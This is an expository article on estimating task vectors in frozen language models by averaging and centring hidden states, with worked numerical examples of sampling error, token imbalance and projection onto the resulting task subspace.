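# Building a Task Subspace from Averaged Hidden States in a Frozen Model

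## What a task vector is and how averaging came to be used

Large language models can switch tasks without retraining. If a prompt lists a few English words with their French translations, the model continues with a translation, and if it lists words with their opposites, the same model continues with an opposite. The model's weights are identical in both cases, so the difference must lie in its internal activity. Since 2023, researchers have tried to isolate that difference as a *task vector*, a direction in the model's activations that marks the task it is performing. One way to find such directions is to run the model on many prompts for each of several tasks, average the activations for each task, and remove what the averages have in common. The remaining vectors span a small *task subspace*, which researchers can use to measure the activations on any new prompt.

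### Hidden states, in-context learning and frozen models

Most current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks), each at a numbered position. An embedding table turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, and an output step then converts the list at a position into probabilities for the next token. In each layer, attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones, and then a small neural network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately.

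Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the vector that the layers update at each position as a *residual stream*. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. A *hidden state* is the value of this stream at one position after one layer. GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters used repeatedly in this literature, has 28 layers and a stream 4,096 numbers wide, so a prompt of 50 tokens yields 1,400 hidden states of 4,096 numbers each.

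The additive structure makes it natural to think of a hidden state as a sum of parts, such as one for the current token and another for the task, but whether the parts separate this neatly has to be measured. Layers compute nonlinear functions of their inputs, so a model could well store "French translation of *cat*" in a way that no sum of a French part and a *cat* part would reproduce.

*In-context learning* is the ability to perform a task from examples in the prompt. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) represents a task t as a mapping g from inputs to outputs. A prompt consists of n *demonstrations*, which are pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) that follow the mapping, and then a query xₙ₊₁ without its answer. The model succeeds if the token it ranks highest is g(xₙ₊₁). Separators such as a tab, a colon or an arrow mark where an input ends and its output begins. The separator after the query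 matters most for what follows, because the model has to produce the answer there.

These methods use a *frozen* model, one whose weights stay fixed while researchers record, analyse or edit its hidden states. Two hidden states from the same layer of a frozen model can differ only because the text before them differed or because someone edited them during processing, which makes it possible to compare tasks.

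### The procedure in four steps

1. **Record.** Run the frozen model on many prompts for each task. Save the hidden state at one chosen layer and one chosen kind of position, for instance the separator after the query.
2. **Average.** For each task, take the mean of its saved hidden states. The particular words vary from prompt to prompt and their effects tend to wash out, while whatever the prompts for that task share remains.
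3. **Centre.** Average the per-task means to obtain the *grand mean*, and subtract it from each of them. The results are the task vectors.
4. **Stack.** Set the task vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix. All their linear combinations together form the task subspace.

Suppose hidden states had only three numbers, and three tasks had the averages (5, 1, 9), (4, 3, 9) and (6, 2, 9). The grand mean is (5, 2, 9), and subtracting it from each average gives the task vectors (0, −1, 0), (−1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0). The third number is the largest in every average, but it becomes zero in the task vectors because it is the same for all three tasks. The task vectors sum to zero, so any two of them determine the third, and the three span only a plane. Adding a fourth task would usually change the grand mean, and therefore every task vector.

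In an older sense, "task vector" means the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of the pretrained model, not a direction in activations. *Task Vector Bases* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the term this way.

### From one patched state to an average

In October 2023 two groups independently reported that a single vector could carry a task from one prompt to another. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, asked whether a model first condenses the demonstrations into a vector and then applies that vector to the query. An ordinary run cannot settle this because the early layers have access to the query, so the supposed task vector may contain part of the answer. The late layers can also still attend to the demonstrations, so they may not depend on the vector.

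Their design removes both possibilities. In a first run, the prompt holds the demonstrations followed by a dummy query, for example "Plum" when the real query is "Corn", and the researchers save the hidden state at the final arrow after layer L. In a second run, the prompt holds only the real query and an arrow. At layer L, they replace the hidden state at the arrow with the saved one and let the remaining layers run. This is called patching. Because the second prompt has no demonstrations, any knowledge of the task beyond what the query itself suggests has to come from the patched vector.

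Hendel and colleagues tried this on 18 simple tasks (letter manipulation, translation, grammar and factual knowledge) in seven models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, choosing L by accuracy on a development set. Patching kept about 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning. Without demonstrations or a patch, the models reached only 10–20%. On naming capitals, for instance, LLaMA 13B scored 17% with the bare query, 84% with the patch and 86% with the full prompt. Individual results varied considerably. On English-to-Spanish translation, the smallest model, Pythia 2.8B, scored 26% with the patch and 76% with the full prompt. LLaMA 30B picked the first item of a list correctly 96% of the time without demonstrations or a patch, so its 98% with the patch is very weak evidence that patching works.

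In a second experiment, the researchers gave the model demonstrations of one task and patched in a vector from another. With demonstrations for the past tense and a vector for the *-ing* form, the model produced the *-ing* form 95% of the time. In two other pairings, it performed the vector's task in 77% and 78% of cases. So the vector can override demonstrations in the prompt, at least for simple tasks with one-token answers, the only kind Hendel and colleagues studied.

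Their vector was still loosely specified. It was a complete hidden state from a single prompt, including whatever that prompt's demonstrations, dummy query and arrow had contributed. When they drew 50 such vectors per task from different prompts, the vectors formed a distinct cluster for each task. This suggests some stability across prompts but doesn't settle which of the 50 is *the* task vector. The experiment also didn't explain what the later layers do with the vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectured that a patched vector works like a single representative demonstration, formed as a linear combination of those in the original prompt.

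Averaging is the obvious way to handle the 50 vectors, and the other group had started from it. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) averaged the last-token hidden states at a given layer across a set of prompts for one task. They then *added* the average to the hidden state at the same layer while the model processed a new query without demonstrations. For antonyms in GPT-J, adding the layer-12 average produced the correct opposite 24.3% of the time. This accuracy is low, but the query contained no hint that opposites were wanted, and Todd and colleagues concluded that the average encodes the task.

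Across six tasks, the plain average raised GPT-J's accuracy only from 5.5% to 9.5% on queries the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations, while a vector built from the outputs of a few selected attention heads reached 57.5%. The plain average helped far more when the prompt already had the right format but the wrong content. When the demonstrations' answers were shuffled, it raised accuracy from 39.1% to 79.5%.

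These figures are lower than Hendel's 80–90%, but the two experiments are hard to compare. In Hendel's antonym test, GPT-J already scored 43% when given only a word and an arrow, and the patch raised this to 68%. Hendel and colleagues also replaced a hidden state, whereas Todd and colleagues added one to another. If all hidden states at a layer share a large common component, adding a raw average to an existing state adds that component a second time, and the result may lie far from anything the later layers normally receive.

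Hidden states do share such a component. Earlier work had found that activations in language models are offset from zero in a consistent direction. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023) builds on this finding and treats each activation as a multiple of the wanted direction, plus a fixed offset, plus noise. Averaging many activations removes the noise but not the offset. Subtracting the mean activation over a sample of general training text removes the offset too. For the same six tasks in GPT-J, subtracting this mean from Todd's plain averages raised accuracy at layer 15 from 29.2% to 45.7%.

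Most of the gain came from capitals and English to French, and at some layers centring did not help. The size of the offset did not seem to predict where centring would help. Without centring, Jorgensen and colleagues obtained 29.2%, about three times Todd's 9.5%, but they worked about halfway up the model, while Todd's group worked about a third of the way up. The choice of layer may therefore matter as much as centring.

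Their centring differs from step three above only in the mean they subtracted, which was taken over general text rather than over the tasks themselves. Subtracting the mean over tasks removes more. If all the prompts consist of word pairs with a colon between them, that format's contribution to the hidden states is common to every task, so subtracting the task mean removes it.

By 2026, there were many methods for building task vectors. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that they vary widely in where and how they extract the vectors, and argues that the field needs a direct criterion of vector quality. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, criticize earlier work more sharply, saying that researchers had mostly picked candidate vectors from a few layers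 or components and judged them by whether an intervention worked, without defining what the vectors were supposed to be. They define a task vector as the mean hidden state for a task minus the overall mean, in the limit of a long context, provided that the limit exists. Under this definition, averaging hidden states estimates a specific quantity, but whether that quantity exists depends on the model and the kind of data.

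### Four artificial settings with known answers

To study that question under controlled conditions, Yan and colleagues used four settings, training small transformers from scratch on sequences they generated. Each sequence comes from one hidden task, which the model can only infer from the tokens.

In the *biased dice* setting, a task is a six-sided die with its own probabilities, and a sequence is 128 independent rolls. Yan and colleagues draw the dice so that every possible set of six probabilities is equally likely.

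In *linear regression*, a task is a list of six weights. The sequence alternates between inputs and outputs. Each input is a random list of six numbers, and each output is the weighted sum of those numbers plus random noise with a variance of 0.25. The model must predict each output from its input and the earlier pairs. This setting is the closest to a prompt with demonstrations.

In the *Markov chain* setting, a task is a table of transition probabilities among six symbols. Each row gives the probabilities of the next symbol given the current one. Each sequence is 192 symbols long.

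The *planted bracket language* is designed to be difficult. Each task is one of the 16,796 balanced strings of 20 brackets. Yan and colleagues generate 192 random background symbols, mark each position with probability 0.25, and write the string's brackets, in order, over the marked positions. For example, the short string () might appear as 3 ( 0 5 1 4 4 ) 2. On average 48 positions are marked, so all 20 brackets nearly always fit, and only background symbols follow them.

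| Setting | What defines a task | What the next token depends on, once the task is known | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased dice | Six probabilities | Nothing earlier in the sequence | 6 |
| Linear regression | Six weights | The current input | 16 |
| Markov chains | A 6 × 6 transition table | The current symbol | 6 |
| Planted brackets | A balanced string of 20 brackets | The brackets planted so far | 6 |

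The third column shows why the bracket language is included. In the first three settings, someone who knew the task would need at most the current token to make the best possible prediction. A model can therefore compress everything earlier into an estimate of the task, and its hidden state might be the sum of a task part and a token part. With planted brackets, even someone who knew the string would have to track how much of it had already appeared, and no fixed window of recent tokens is enough to determine that. Averaging by task should therefore be most likely to fail in this setting.

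All the models are tiny by current standards. The hidden state has 128 numbers in every setting, and training takes between 10 minutes and an hour on a single consumer graphics card. The regression model has 16 layers, more than the others, following earlier work on in-context regression.

In the first three settings, the training data centre on three main tasks, which Yan and colleagues call "major". They draw these tasks at random before training and keep them fixed. The simplest models train only on these three. For the others, 90% of the sequences come from the main tasks and 10% from a pool of up to 1,024 minor ones. Each main task then supplies 30% of the data, while a minor task in the largest pool supplies about 0.01%, too little for the model to memorise it. The three main tasks provide three averages, which define the plane onto which later measurements project hidden states.

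Because the tasks are synthetic, the right answers are available. The task behind each sequence is known with certainty, so no average mixes tasks by mistake. The dice and Markov settings each have three tasks and six symbols, which makes only 18 task-token pairs, few enough to average each one separately and test whether task and token effects are additive. The *posterior*, the probability of each task given the tokens so far, follows exactly from Bayes' rule. If one die rolls a six half the time and another a tenth of the time, and both were equally likely at the start, two sixes in a row make the odds 25 to 1 in favour of the first. Any claim that a hidden state tracks the evidence for a task can be checked against the exact posterior at each position. A newly drawn die or transition table has zero probability of matching one from training, so it is clearly an unfamiliar task.

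None of this is available for a pretrained language model. Nobody has a list of the tasks in its training text or knows how often each occurred, its vocabulary is too large to average over every pairing of task and token, and there is no true posterior to compare with. Yan and colleagues also apply the procedure to pretrained models, using word tasks from Todd's collection, but they look for the same qualitative patterns in these models and run the formal tests only on the small ones.

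## Collecting hidden states and averaging them by task

Before averaging, a researcher must choose the tasks, write the prompts and decide at which token to read the hidden state. Adding prompts later reduces random error, but it cannot correct a badly chosen token position or a difference in vocabulary between the tasks.

### Choosing tasks and prompts

Yan and colleagues began their word-task experiment by checking the model's accuracy, because a model that cannot perform a task may have no consistent internal state for it. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7.6 billion parameters, prompts with 20 demonstrations for each candidate task and tested it on 20 other words. They then chose three tasks that differed clearly in meaning and that the model performed reasonably well. It scored 71.7% on English-to-French translation, 60.0% on antonyms and 96.7% on the past tense.

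A model can have the right task and still give an answer that is scored as wrong. The scoring compares the model's next token with one listed answer, so "large" counts as an error if the list gives "big" as the opposite of "small". Yan and colleagues later ran the procedure on 12 models, using all 12 word tasks without screening them first. Llama 3 8B had a median accuracy of 8%, yet coordinates computed from its averages were enough to identify the right task out of five on practically every new prompt. The averages can therefore be usable even when accuracy is low. But prompts for different tasks also contain different kinds of words, and this alone could separate the averages.

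Todd and colleagues used a stricter screen for their function vectors. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) describes their procedure as averaging only over prompts that the model answers correctly. This excludes cases where the model was not following the task, but it also biases each average toward easy words, possibly by different amounts for different tasks.

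Yan and colleagues averaged hidden states over 100 prompts per task. Each prompt had 20 demonstrations, one per line, with a colon between the word and its answer, and ended with a query word and a colon. They drew the word pairs from a support pool of 200 per task and used another 60 prompts per task, with different query words, for evaluation. Separate evaluation prompts matter because each hidden state shifts its own task's average toward itself. This effect is small with 100 prompts, since each contributes 1% of the average, but with three prompts each would contribute a third, and testing on the same prompts would make the averages look much better than they are.

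The 100 prompts also overlap. They contain 2,000 demonstrations drawn from 200 pairs, so each pair appears about ten times. Drawing more prompts from the same pool would bring the average closer to the mean for that pool, but not necessarily to the mean for all the words that fit the task. The researcher needs a larger pool to estimate that broader mean more closely.

### Choosing the position

In the word tasks, Yan and colleagues read the hidden state at the colon after the query, where the model has to produce the answer. The colon is the same in every prompt, so it cannot cause differences between the averages.

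Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, found direct evidence that task information gathers at the separator. They studied Gemma-1 2B, a small Google model, with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features. Some of these features made the model perform a particular task when added to a prompt without demonstrations. In prompts with an arrow between input and output, 89.8% of these task features' total activation fell on the arrows, 6.5% on the outputs and 3.2% on the inputs. In ordinary text, an antonym feature was active on "and" in "hot and cold". This suggests that task information gathers at the position just before the answer, whatever token is there.

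Small models trained from scratch can behave differently. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained three-layer transformers on linear regression and found no trace of the task when a separator came between each input and its output. Without the separator, the hidden states at the output tokens began to cluster by task. They suggest that pretrained models use an arrow's meaning in ordinary text, while the separator in the researchers' own data was only a placeholder.

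For their own regression model, Yan and colleagues read the hidden states at the input positions, where the model has to predict the output. These states also reflect the current input, but the inputs are random and have the same distribution in every task, so averaging removes their effect. Yang and colleagues wanted to patch single hidden states into a new prompt, and a state that already contains an input is less suitable for that.

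In the other artificial settings, the model makes a prediction at every token, so any position could work. Yan and colleagues average over a window of about 15 to 30 consecutive positions late in the sequence. Early positions have too little context to identify the task, so they are far from the long-context limit in the paper's definition.

Averaging hidden states from an early window would make the estimated task vectors too short. Suppose that after a few tokens the true task has a probability of 0.6 and the two others 0.2 each, and that the hidden state mixes the three task vectors in these proportions. The task vectors sum to zero, so the two wrong ones add up to the negative of the right one, and the mixture is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 times the right vector. Using more sequences would make the estimate more precise but would not correct its length.

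A later window is not better in every model, however. In Yang and colleagues' regression experiments, task vectors became more distinct until extra examples stopped improving the predictions, and then tended to disperse. A late window works well in Yan and colleagues' simplest models, perhaps because those models had only three tasks, while Yang and colleagues drew theirs from a continuous range.

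Yan and colleagues also tested personas, using chat models that had read first-person statements by, for example, someone very agreeable. They read the final token of the line "Another statement about myself:", which was identical in every prompt. Their choices for the different settings were:

| Setting | Position | Data behind each task's average |
|---|---|---|
| Word tasks | Colon after the query | 100 prompts with 20 demonstrations each |
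| Dice and Markov chains | 15–30 late positions | 1,024 sequences |
| Linear regression | Late input positions | 1,024 sequences |
| Personas | Final token of a fixed line | 3 contexts of 128 statements each |

The layer matters as well, and a later section deals with how to choose it.

### The averaging formula and what centring removes

Let hᵢ be the hidden state from prompt i, and suppose there are K tasks with n prompts each. The average for task k is

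mₖ = (1/n) Σ hᵢ, summing over the prompts of task k.

The grand mean is m̄ = (m₁ + … + m_K)/K, and the estimated task vector is

θ̂ₖ = mₖ − m̄.

If we use a window of positions, the first sum runs over positions as well as sequences, and we divide by the total number of hidden states in the sum. The K task vectors sum to (m₁ + … + m_K) − K·m̄, which is zero because m̄ is the mean of m₁, …, m_K.

If the tasks have different numbers of prompts, the grand mean should still give every task equal weight. Averaging the hidden states from 300 antonym prompts and 100 translation prompts together would put the centre three times as close to the antonym average as to the translation average, only because the researcher collected more antonym prompts.

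Centring is closely related to the *difference of means*, the usual way to compute steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to hidden states to change a model's behaviour. This method subtracts the average hidden state over prompts without some property from the average over prompts with it. With K tasks, a centred task vector equals (1 − 1/K) times the difference between that task's average and the mean of the other tasks' averages, so with two tasks it is half the difference of means. When no matched contrast set exists, researchers often subtract the mean of the full dataset instead. According to *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), this reduces the influence of general model biases.

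Centring removes constant offsets and the effects of a shared prompt format, but it also removes anything the chosen tasks themselves have in common. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that the translation tasks they studied shared a generic translation feature, with a separate feature for the language. If a researcher uses only English to French, English to Spanish and English to German, and the three averages contain the same translation component T, centring removes T completely. The resulting vectors represent only how the three languages differ.

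Adding antonyms as a fourth task makes T reappear in the task vectors. The grand mean now contains ¾T, so each translation vector keeps ¼T and the antonym vector receives −¾T, although the model's processing of antonyms has not changed. A task vector therefore describes a task relative to the others in the set. Vectors from two studies with different task sets are not directly comparable, even if the studies use the same model, layer and prompts.

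The length of the context can also shift hidden states. In the persona experiment, Yan and colleagues removed this effect by taking each evaluation state and subtracting the mean over the three personas at the same number of statements. Otherwise, a change caused only by a longer prompt could look like movement toward one of the personas.

Averaging by task is also equivalent to a simple regression. A researcher could label each prompt with its task and look for vectors b₁, …, b_K that minimise the total squared distance between each hidden state and the vector for its task. For a single task, this total splits into two parts:

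Σ‖hᵢ − bₖ‖² = Σ‖hᵢ − mₖ‖² + n‖mₖ − bₖ‖².

The cross term vanishes because deviations from a mean sum to zero. Only the last term depends on bₖ, and it reaches zero when bₖ = mₖ, so least squares returns the task averages exactly. If the regression has an intercept and the task coefficients must sum to zero, the intercept is the grand mean and the coefficients are the task vectors. The averages and such a regression must therefore agree, so their agreement isn't independent evidence that the averages are right.

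### How many prompts an average needs

Let S be the total within-task variance, meaning the expected squared distance between a hidden state and the true mean for its task. The average of n independent prompts then has an expected squared error of S/n. A task vector has a slightly smaller error because the grand mean contains part of the same error, which cancels. The task's own average enters the formula with weight 1 − 1/K, and each of the K − 1 others with weight −1/K. Independent errors combine according to their squared weights, and

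(1 − 1/K)² + (K − 1)/K² = 1 − 1/K,

so the expected squared error of a task vector is (S/n)(1 − 1/K).

For example, if S = 300, n = 100 and K = 3, the error is 3 × ⅔ = 2. If the task vector's squared length is 50, the error is 4% of that. Random error is nearly perpendicular to the vector in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the cosine between the estimate and the true vector would be about 0.98. Reducing the error to 1% would take 400 prompts. If the squared length were only 5, the same 100 prompts would leave an error of 40%. The number of prompts needed therefore depends on S and the task vector's length, which a researcher should estimate from the data.

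*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves the same rate for a closely related case, the difference between a fixed average for one concept and an average over N random samples. The variance of this difference is proportional to 1/N, and the constant is the trace of the samples' covariance matrix, the same quantity as S.

Researchers have used very different numbers of examples. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists the number of contrast examples, the layer and the position among the main differences between methods for building steering vectors. Activation Addition, for instance, subtracts the activations for one prompt from those for another, while Contrastive Activation Addition averages such differences over many pairs.

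*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on sample size by comparing steering vectors from small samples with a reference vector from 500 samples. For most datasets, the cosine with the reference was above 0.9 at 100 samples and above 0.95 at 150, though convergence varied between datasets. Even if the reference is exact, a cosine of 0.9 allows an error of about 23% of the vector's squared length, and a cosine of 0.95 allows about 11%. So 100 prompts is a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't guarantee the 4% error in the example above.

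In small models, single hidden states can be very noisy. Yang and colleagues varied the number of prompts used for each task vector from 1 to 50 in their regression model. With one prompt, the vector worked no better than guessing, and performance improved steadily with more prompts. With 50, the mean squared error was about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for guessing. Hendel and colleagues, by contrast, obtained most of a large model's accuracy by patching in a state from one prompt.

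The formula assumes independent prompts, but neighbouring positions in one sequence are far from independent. The hidden states at positions 150 and 151 follow almost the same text, so misleading early tokens affect both. If any two positions in a window of 20 have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the window's average is (1 + 19 × 0.5)/20 = 0.525 times the variance of a single position. Averaging the 20 positions therefore reduces the variance about as much as averaging two independent ones. At this correlation, even an infinitely long window would not reduce it further than two independent positions would.

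A window is still useful because the current token changes between positions, so its effect partly averages out. But the number of sequences is a safer measure of sample size than the number of hidden states. The choice of measure matters little in the artificial settings, since 1,024 sequences per task would give a small error even if each sequence counted as only one sample.

### When tasks use different tokens

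More data reduces random error but not the error from an imbalance between tasks. Suppose each hidden state is a single number, the sum of a task effect and a token effect. Task A contributes +1 and task B contributes −1. The current token contributes +4 if it is the first of two possible tokens and −4 if it is the second. If both tokens were equally common in both tasks, the averages would equal the task effects, +1 and −1.

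Now suppose that task A shows the first token 75% of the time and task B only 25% of the time. The averages become

- task A: 1 + 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 4 = +3
- task B: −1 + 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 4 = −3

The grand mean is zero, so centring changes nothing, and the estimated task effects are three times too large. If the frequencies were reversed, the averages would be −1 for task A and +1 for task B, and both task vectors would point in the wrong direction. Collecting a million prompts would make these estimates more precise but would not correct them.

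One remedy is to read every hidden state at the same token. If all the states come from the first token, the averages are 5 and 3, the grand mean is 4, and the task effects are +1 and −1. The colon in the word tasks and the fixed final line in the persona prompts both provide such a shared token. This controls only the current token, so the query word just before the colon still differs between tasks. A later section discusses the concern that the averages reflect such words.

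The other remedy is to average each combination of task and token separately and then give the tokens equal weight. Task A has averages of 5 and −3, whose mean is 1, and task B has 3 and −5, whose mean is −1. A regression on both task and token labels gives the same result here because the effects simply add up. Equal weighting reduces precision somewhat. If 75 of task A's 100 prompts have the first token and 25 have the second, the equally weighted mean has a third more sampling variance than it would with an equal split, because half of the mean depends on only 25 prompts. The method fails if a token never occurs with one of the tasks.

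*Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) states this condition explicitly in a proof. The proof treats the activation for a problem with three inputs, A, B and C, as an overall mean plus separate effects of the inputs and effects of their combinations. Averaging the activations over all problems with the same difference B − A and subtracting the overall mean isolates the effect of that difference. This works because the separate effects of A, B and C each average to zero within that group, which does not happen in the example with two tokens.

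The problem arises in the dice experiment because a task is just a set of token frequencies. If a die often rolls a six, many of its hidden states are read at a six, so their plain average includes more of that token's effect. Yan and colleagues use plain averages to estimate their task vectors, but weight the tokens equally when they test whether task and token effects are additive. For each task, the two estimates can differ by the average token effect, weighted by that task's token frequencies.

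In the Markov model, Yan and colleagues also tried an estimator that accounts for the current token, and it gave nearly the same results as plain averaging. The imbalance therefore seems to do little harm there. They tested this only on Markov chains, so the result may not hold for dice, where the token frequencies define the task. Regression doesn't have this problem because its inputs have the same distribution in every task.

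### Checking whether the averages are repeatable

To check for sampling error, one can split the data in half, compute the task vectors from each half and compare them. Yan and colleagues did this for Markov models whose training data included many minor tasks. They measured the overlap between the two task subspaces as the mean squared cosine of the angles between them, which is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. The overlap ranged from 0.92 to 0.999, whereas two random planes in the model's 128-dimensional space would have an overlap of about 0.016 on average. If the angles are equal, an overlap of 0.92 corresponds to about 16 degrees and 0.999 to about 2 degrees.

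This is strong evidence that the subspace does not depend on which sequences were used to build it. It is weaker evidence about the individual task vectors, which could shift within the same plane without changing the overlap. It also cannot detect an imbalance in token frequencies. In the two-token example, both halves would give +3 and −3 and agree perfectly.

The persona experiment had much less data, with only three contexts per vector. Yan and colleagues rebuilt each persona's vector from two of them and computed the coordinate of the third on the rebuilt vector. A perfect match would give 1, and the average was 0.94. So few contexts may be enough because each one contains 128 statements, which the model has combined into a single hidden state.

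However, the three contexts were not fully independent. Their statements came from a pool of 200 per persona, so any two contexts of 128 must have shared at least 56. This overlap could make the vectors look more stable than they would with entirely new statements. But contexts built from a separate set of 200 statements reached an average coordinate of 0.96, which suggests the overlap had little effect.

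Repeating the whole procedure is a broader check because it also shows how much the final result varies. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* reports the mean and standard deviation of accuracy over five independent trials, using test queries that did not appear among the earlier queries.

None of these checks varies the form of the prompt, which can matter more than the sample. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) compares steering vectors built from the same 250 samples with different types of prompt. The cosines between them ranged from 0.07 (almost perpendicular) to 0.86. Each vector is a difference of means within one prompt type, which cancels any constant effect of the format. The format must therefore have changed the direction itself, since random error is unlikely to explain a cosine as low as 0.07 at this sample size. Word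 tasks may be less sensitive than the behaviours in that study. Still, a researcher who wants to claim that a vector represents a task in general should rebuild it with a different separator or layout and compare the two directions.

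## Stacking the averages into a basis and projecting onto it

A researcher can use the task vectors to compare any hidden state with all the tasks at once. *Projection R²* measures how much of the state lies in the task subspace, and the *task coordinates* describe that part as a mixture of tasks. Both are needed because one coordinate can be clearly the largest even when hardly any of the state lies in the subspace.

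This section uses a small example throughout. The three word tasks are the ones Yan and colleagues chose for Qwen2.5-7B, but the hidden states are invented and have only four numbers each.

| Task | Average hidden state | Task vector |
|---|---|---|
| English to French | (5, 1, 2, 0) | (2, −1, −1, 0) |
| Antonyms | (2, 4, 2, 0) | (−1, 2, −1, 0) |
| Past tense | (2, 1, 5, 0) | (−1, −1, 2, 0) |

The grand mean is (3, 2, 3, 0).

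### The matrix Θ and its rank

Let Θ be the matrix whose columns are the task vectors θ₁, …, θ_K. It has one row for each number in a hidden state and one column for each task, so here it is 4 × 3. Multiplying Θ by a list of weights β gives β₁θ₁ + … + β_Kθ_K, a point in the task subspace.

Because the task vectors sum to zero, the last column is a linear combination of the first K − 1, so the subspace has at most K − 1 dimensions. Twelve tasks, for example, give at most eleven. The number can be lower. With three tasks, if one task's average lay exactly halfway between the other two, all three task vectors would lie on a single line, and the subspace would have one dimension instead of two.

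Stacking the averages without centring them would usually add a dimension that isn't useful. In the example, the uncentred averages span every vector whose fourth number is zero. The state (3.2, 1.9, 2.9, 1.5) has a squared length of 24.51, of which 22.26, or 91%, lies in that larger space. Nearly all of this comes from the grand mean, which every state shares. After centring, the proportion falls to 3%.

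### The projector

Projecting a centred state x onto the subspace means finding the point of the subspace nearest to x. The textbook formula is Θ(ΘᵀΘ)⁻¹Θᵀx, where ΘᵀΘ is the K × K table of inner products between task vectors. In the example, each vector has an inner product of 6 with itself and −3 with each of the others. Every row of the table sums to 6 − 3 − 3 = 0, so the table has no inverse. This is true for any set of centred vectors, because the vectors sum to zero and so each row of their table does too.

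Yan and colleagues therefore use the pseudoinverse, written ⁺, which inverts a matrix in the directions where it is nonzero and returns zero in the rest:

P = Θ(ΘᵀΘ)⁺Θᵀ.

This equals ΘΘ⁺. *Spectral Condition Numbers of Orthogonal Projections and Full Rank Linear Least Squares Residuals* (2010) states that, for any matrix A, AA⁺ is the orthogonal projector onto the space spanned by A's columns, whether or not those columns are independent.

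In the example, P subtracts the mean of the first three numbers from each of them and sets the fourth to zero. For the state (4.1, 1.6, 2.3, 0.5), subtracting the grand mean gives x = (1.1, −0.4, −0.7, 0.5). The first three numbers of x already sum to zero, so Px = (1.1, −0.4, −0.7, 0).

A singular value decomposition reaches the same projector by another route. It writes Θ as UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U are perpendicular vectors of length one, Σ contains the singular values on its diagonal, and V contains the matching combinations of tasks. A singular value measures how far the task vectors extend in one direction. Keeping only the directions with nonzero singular values, we have ΘᵀΘ = VΣ²Vᵀ, and so

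P = UΣVᵀ · VΣ⁻²Vᵀ · VΣUᵀ = UUᵀ.

The singular values in the example are 3, 3 and 0. One possible U has the columns (2, −1, −1, 0)/√6 and (0, 1, −1, 0)/√2, and UUᵀ equals P.

In practice, U is more convenient than P. For GPT-J, whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers, P would have almost 17 million entries, while U has 8,192 for three tasks. The decomposition also shows which singular values are close to zero. Rounding usually turns an exact zero into a tiny positive number, and dividing by that number's square would ruin the result, so numerical software treats values below a cutoff as zero.

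### One plane, many sets of vectors

Rotating the columns of U within the plane does not change the projector P. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) uses this fact to define the distance between two subspaces as the difference between their projectors. Any other set of vectors that spans the plane would give the same P and R².

A high R² cannot show that the task vectors have the right names, because R² depends only on the plane they span, while each name belongs to an individual vector. For example, reversing the sign of all three vectors would leave their sum at zero and keep the plane and every R² the same. But the coordinates of the state (4.1, 1.6, 2.3, 0.5) would change from 0.7 for French, 0.2 for antonyms and 0.1 for the past tense to −0.03, 0.47 and 0.57, so the past tense would appear to be the main task. A later section describes interventions that keep the plane and change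 the vectors within it.

The names come from the labels on the prompts. Yan and colleagues also tried finding the vectors without labels, by clustering the hidden states of a small Markov model. The clusters matched the tasks, but the geometry didn't show which cluster was which task, so they named each cluster after its most common task.

The columns of U are even less suitable for naming with labels such as "translation axis". In the example both nonzero singular values are 3, so any pair of perpendicular unit vectors in the plane is a valid choice. When two singular values are close but not equal, the data determine their columns, but a small change in the data can rotate them a lot. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* gives a two-dimensional example in which an arbitrarily small change to a matrix turns its leading eigenvector by 45 degrees because the two eigenvalues are almost equal,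 while the plane spanned by both eigenvectors stays the same.

### Task coordinates

The task coordinates are the weights β with which the task vectors best reproduce x. These weights are not unique without a further condition, because the task vectors sum to zero. Adding the same number to every weight therefore gives the same point. For the state above, the weights (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.6, 0.1, 0) and (10.7, 10.2, 10.1) all give (1.1, −0.4, −0.7, 0).

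Requiring the weights to sum to one selects (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). This doesn't worsen the fit, because any set of weights can be shifted until its sum is one. It also gives the weights a simple interpretation in terms of the original averages. When the weights sum to one,

m̄ + β₁θ₁ + … + β_Kθ_K = β₁m₁ + … + β_Km_K,

so the fitted point is a weighted average of the task averages. Here, 0.7 × (5, 1, 2, 0) + 0.2 × (2, 4, 2, 0) + 0.1 × (2, 1, 5, 0) = (4.1, 1.6, 2.3, 0). A state located exactly at the French average has coordinates (1, 0, 0), and the grand mean has (⅓, ⅓, ⅓).

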